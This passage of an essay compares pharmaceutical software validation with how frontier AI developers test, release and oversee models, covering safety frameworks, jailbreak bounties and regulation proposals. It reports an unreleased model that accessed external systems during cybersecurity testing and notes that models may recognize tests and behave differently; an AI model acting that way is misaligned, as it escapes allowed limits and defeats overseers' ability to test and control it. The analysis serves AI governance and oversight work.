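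The current Annex 11 already requires formal agreements with suppliers and a risk assessment to decide whether an audit is needed, as ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on EU GMP Guideline Annex 11* sets out. Section 7 of the draft revision goes into more detail. The regulated user stays fully responsible and must audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly, in proportion to the risk. It has to oversee the service against agreed performance measures, and staff must be able to show and explain the documentation at the company's own site. The contract must also cover:

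- reporting of incidents and quality problems
- the conditions for audits, and support during inspections
- the process for releasing new versions, and the company's opportunity to test them first
- an exit strategy that lets the company keep control of its data.

The third item is the most important for a model, but the draft sets no minimum notice period. The fourth protects the company's data but not the model. If the supplier goes out of business, the company may keep every deviation report it sent but have no tool to sort them.

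FDA's advice on vendors is more flexible. In one example from the software assurance guidance, a manufacturer uses a hosted project management program that updates automatically. The vendor documents the changes, its tests and the results. The manufacturer assesses how each update affects its intended use, tests in proportion to the risk and keeps a record. The example does not specify that the manufacturer sees an update before it takes effect. That may be acceptable for project plans, where a failure would not foreseeably compromise safety, but not for the vial model, which could accept thousands of vials before anyone read the vendor's summary. Such a summary is also less informative for a model, because a note like "improved accuracy on glass" doesn't identify which cracks the new version misses.

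### Evidence that hosted models change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 got better at some other tasks, but it also began to add formatting marks around the programs it wrote, so fewer of them ran without editing.

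It is easy to read too much into the study. An early version tested only prime numbers, and the measured fall in accuracy was much steeper, from 98% to 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March version of the model tended to call every number prime, while the June version tended to call every number composite. The fall therefore reflects a change in the model's default answer more than a loss of mathematical ability. Similarly, the formatting marks did not make the programs worse. The models tested are also long out of date.

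For a company that depends on a hosted model, though, a change in the model's behavior can be as disruptive as a loss of ability. Suppose the language model that routes deviation reports starts to answer "Sterility department" instead of "sterility". The company's software accepts only the three exact names, so it would send every such report to a person, which is safe but could overwhelm the staff. It would be worse if the model started to answer "equipment" in doubtful cases, because every answer would look valid.

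### Pinning, notice and withdrawal

Companies usually guard against supplier updates by version pinning, in which their software requests a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest. Several suppliers of language models offer this. Chen and colleagues compared dated versions from March and June, so a company that had pinned the March version would have kept it until it chose to switch.

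The supplier of a pinned model can still change its servers, its safety filters or the hidden instructions it adds to each request. The company could therefore send the same 100 stored reports to the model every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. Because the output can vary, one changed answer means little, but ten would justify a call to the supplier. The company should not use these reports in an acceptance test, since the supplier receives them every day. The contract should also forbid the supplier to train on anything the company sends, because a future version might otherwise have learned from the acceptance test reports.

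A pinned version also has an end date, because suppliers withdraw old models. Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice, and the company needs two weeks to adapt its instructions to the new version, three to run and review the acceptance test, and four to approve the change. That is 63 days, even if the test succeeds the first time. If it fails, the company has no validated model. The company could negotiate six months' notice, or choose a model whose parameters it can keep and run itself. In either case, it needs people who stay in practice at routing reports without the tool.

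## What frontier AI developers can take from pharmaceutical validation

The vial company's language model may come from one of the few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These developers also have to decide whether each new version is fit for release, but they have no equivalent of Annex 11 and largely write their own rules.

### How developers justify a release

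Developers set out these rules in safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards. One is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has thresholds, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that crosses one until its safeguards are sufficient.

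Developers use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. Under the framework, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards but did not have to abandon the model.

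The results appear in system cards, which developers publish with new models. Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a safety case, the kind of structured argument that AMLAS produces. The section on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) makes eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, including one based on experience with earlier models and another on Anthropic's alignment tests.

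Developers also have some outside rules to follow. OpenAI (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they would accept and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. They also report to the EU's AI Office on each model the chapter covers and on serious incidents.

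### Criteria and test data

No published study appears to have tested pharmaceutical validation at an AI laboratory, so the judgements here about which practices would help are inferences, mostly from the vial line.

The vial company must approve its acceptance criteria before the test. Frontier developers do this only in part. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research shows why. One way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress, turning a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. Anthropic would then have to judge whether automation plausibly caused the change or whether extra staff and computing power explained it. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded in the policy's online history that ruling out an earlier threshold of this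 kind was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

That is a good reason not to fix every test in a policy meant to last for years, but developers could still fix them a week before each evaluation, which is all draft Annex 22 would require. A developer could write down which results would make it delay the model, and publish that record after the evaluation. This would probably help, because a developer with a launch date faces the same temptation as a vial company that has just seen a score of 83%.

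Anthropic also used human performance as the benchmark for one of its safeguards, as in the "no decrease" clause. In February 2026 it set a goal that its in-house search for jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) should match or exceed the combined findings of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September and declared the goal met in October. The measure was loose because Anthropic had to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and two assessors could disagree about that.

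Anthropic's rules on risk reports and governance have no clause on keeping test data from the people who train the model. Such a clause would matter most for tests of behaviour, such as honesty, because a model trained on the test scenarios will look safer than it is. In a test of weapons knowledge, a model that has seen the questions will probably look more dangerous than it is, which is an expensive error but on the side of caution. Outside evaluators could keep the behavioural scenarios private, as long as the developer does not store the prompts during testing and train on them later.

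Developers can also make the opposite mistake in capability tests and underestimate what the model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model gets several tries and the best one counts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of tries, a single run will usually miss it, but someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

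### Retesting and the power to stop a release

Under Anthropic's policy, the main trigger for a new risk analysis between regular reports is a significant rise in capability or risk. The vial company has to assess every change, even one that doesn't improve its model. AI developers would benefit from the stricter rule, because an update can weaken a safeguard without making the model more capable, just as a retrained vial model can start to miss cracks. Repeating every evaluation after each small update would be excessive, but a developer could rerun a fixed set of harmful requests and record why it did no further testing.

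Timing is a bigger difference. A drug company cannot use a model for GxP work until the company has released it, but a frontier developer often uses a new model internally before the public can use it. The policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The model may already be in use by then, although the August report describes a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise lists separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

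A drug maker's quality unit can reject a batch or a procedure. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the assessment themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks. The officer has formal authority but shares the final decision with the person responsible for the company's revenue, and the policy does not explain what happens if they disagree.

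A voluntary unit is also easy to reorganize. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders have little means of checking which account is right. A drug maker cannot abolish its quality unit, because the law requires one and an inspector would ask to see its signatures. Of all the practices compared here, a legally required unit with the power to reject would probably help developers most, because better tests are of little use if nobody can act on a bad result.

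### Deviations and inspections

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company commits to investigating reports, correcting confirmed breaches, keeping a record and updating the board every quarter. Its published 2024 review found four shortfalls that in its view posed minimal risk. One was a set of evaluations completed three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. That may have been the right decision, but an inspector would be wary of a company that extends a deadline after missing it, and would want evidence that the longer interval led to better tests.

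OpenAI had a more serious deviation in 2026, when an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded by tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of models under test. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) and began to rewrite its framework. A drug maker would recognize these as corrective actions, but it would also have to check some months later that they had worked and show an inspector the evidence.

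Developers would benefit from adopting that last step and publishing enough detail for competitors to learn from. FDA's warning letter to Purolea was useful to other drug makers because it was public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a proposal in July 2026 on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need.

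METR's reviews of Anthropic already resemble inspections in some ways. For a pilot in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a report from February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot has protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

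However, all of these reviewers work by invitation. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the trust requests one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not judge the outcome. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would help most at companies that would never invite a reviewer.

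### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for some of this to become law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation built on five principles. The details in the table come from Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and the comparisons in the right-hand column are inferences.

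| Proposal | Closest practice for medicines |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Risk assessment and deviation reports |
| Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with government power to block training, internal use or release | Approval of a medicine before sale |
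| Evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee | Inspection, but continuous |
| A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors | Quarantine of a batch until the quality unit releases it |
| Limits on the pace of progress across the industry | None |

The power to block a release is the most important addition. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes a proposed framework that lacks it. Under that framework, CAISI, a US government centre, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not stop the release. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the protection would depend on how many staff CAISI had.

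Embedded evaluators could see how a company reaches its decisions, while a visiting inspector mostly sees the records. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models. A waiting period like this helps only if someone uses it for testing and a bad result extends it.

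David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and that the plan cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

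Fixed costs are a problem in validation, especially for small producers. The vial company needs 299 cracked vials to show 99% detection whether it fills ten batches a year or a thousand. Similarly, a $5 million AI evaluation would add 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and 250% to the cost of one that took $2 million. But Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Fixed costs would be a much weaker objection to a law that applied only to those laboratories than to one that extended the same duties to every custom model. VandeHei and Allen mention the opposite worry, that small models which anyone can download and modify may have few guardrails, so a narrow law would leave them uncovered.

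Amodei's commercial interest also deserves scrutiny. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay in September by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. His commercial interest is a reason to keep Anthropic from choosing the evaluators or writing the acceptance criteria, though it does not make the rule he proposes a bad one.

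By early December 2026, Amodei's calls had produced no new US law. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models in the meantime. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can choose to end it.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Several authors have compared AI oversight with drug regulation, but they have mostly looked at how regulators approve products, not at how factories validate software. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a US agency that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market until it had reviewed them. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) drew lessons from the FDA for general-purpose models, including approval gates at which the developer has to prove safety. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is more doubtful,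 arguing that the product is hard to define, that the harms are deeply uncertain and may spread, and that many parties share in building and using a model.

Defining the product is also where validation becomes difficult for general-purpose models. The vial company could describe its model's intended use in a ten-row table. A general-purpose model may receive a request for a poem, a tax return or a piece of malware, in any language. A process expert at the factory knows which kinds of vial the line produces, but nobody has that knowledge about everything people will ask a chatbot. This lack of knowledge is the problem, rather than the number of possible inputs, since the number of possible vial photographs is also enormous. Even a crude division into 1,000 tasks and 50 languages gives 50,000 subgroups. At 299 cases each, the test would need about 15 million cases, all with expert-checked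 answers.

Validation still works for a narrowly defined use. The vial company can test how well a frontier model routes deviation reports without testing it on unrelated tasks. Developers can likewise validate parts of their own systems that have a defined task. For example, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that screen for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could give such a classifier an intended use, subgroups and acceptance criteria much like those of the vial model.

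A safeguard on a frontier AI model faces people trying to defeat it, unlike a model that inspects vials for cracks. The sample size formula assumes random draws, but an attacker searches for the cases the model gets wrong. If a safeguard fails on one harmful prompt in 100,000, it would pass a test of 299 random prompts 99.7% of the time. An attacker with a program that tried 100,000 random prompts would have a 63% chance of finding a failure, and could then post it online for others to reuse. For deliberate misuse, a bug bounty or a team of hired attackers gives more relevant evidence than a random sample because it measures how much effort a break-in takes, although the result applies only to the methods the testers thought of.

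AI developers also cannot measure the rate of the worst harms by sampling. A drug maker can accept a rate of one undetected cracked vial in 100,000 and count cracks to check that rate. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. No developer can wait for several of these to happen, and ordinary reliability testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Developers instead test whether a model has the abilities that such an attack would require, or argue that their safeguards would stop it.

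Risk arguments are imprecise when they state probabilities in words. Anthropic claims that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is 0.8%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%, or 40 times lower. A regulator would need agreed numbers, or at least ranges, before it could set an acceptance criterion.

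Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even a well-chosen sample no longer represents real use.

A vial model on a test bench cannot hurt anyone, whatever it outputs, but OpenAI's model reached outside systems during a test. An AI developer therefore needs a form of release control before testing starts. Someone should have to approve the isolation of the test environment as formally as a drug maker approves the release of a batch.

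### Paperwork and accountability

Some people at the laboratories would see much of this as a burden on the work that makes models safer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the staff member who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy welcomed the removal of some old requirements that "were distorting our safety efforts". The 2024 review contains a plausible example. The policy had called for evaluations that established a sixfold safety margin for future growth in scale, but Anthropic had no technique that could predict such a margin with confidence, so it could not truthfully report that it had met the requirement.

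Slow procedures can also fall behind the technology. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. If a law specified today's tests in detail, developers might still be running them after the tests stopped measuring anything useful.

Medicines regulators have also faced complaints that validation is too burdensome. FDA describes its software assurance method as "least-burdensome", meaning that a company does only as much validation as the risk calls for. Device makers had asked for clearer expectations and for an approach that suited software developed in short cycles. Companies therefore have options between documenting everything and documenting nothing.

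The case for keeping firm commitments is that other people rely on them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says the February rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful competitors could set the pace. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it would not follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

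The Purolea case supports the argument for accountability. FDA had to prove only that the quality unit had not reviewed an AI-written specification, not that the specification had harmed a patient. An AI developer that releases a harmful model can more easily say that it used its best judgement, because its framework often leaves the decision to judgement.

A fair way to separate the two kinds of record is to ask whether anyone would decide differently if the record were missing or unfavourable. By that standard, a developer should keep the signed release decision and the reasons for it, the criteria written before the test, the list of failed evaluations, and the hash of the version tested. These records cost little compared with training a frontier model. The developer could drop a margin that nobody can measure, or a long report that repeats the previous one.

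Records of how a model was built may matter even more for frontier models than for the vial line, because sampling can establish much less about a frontier model. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The logs would be more useful to outsiders if an inspector had the right to read them.
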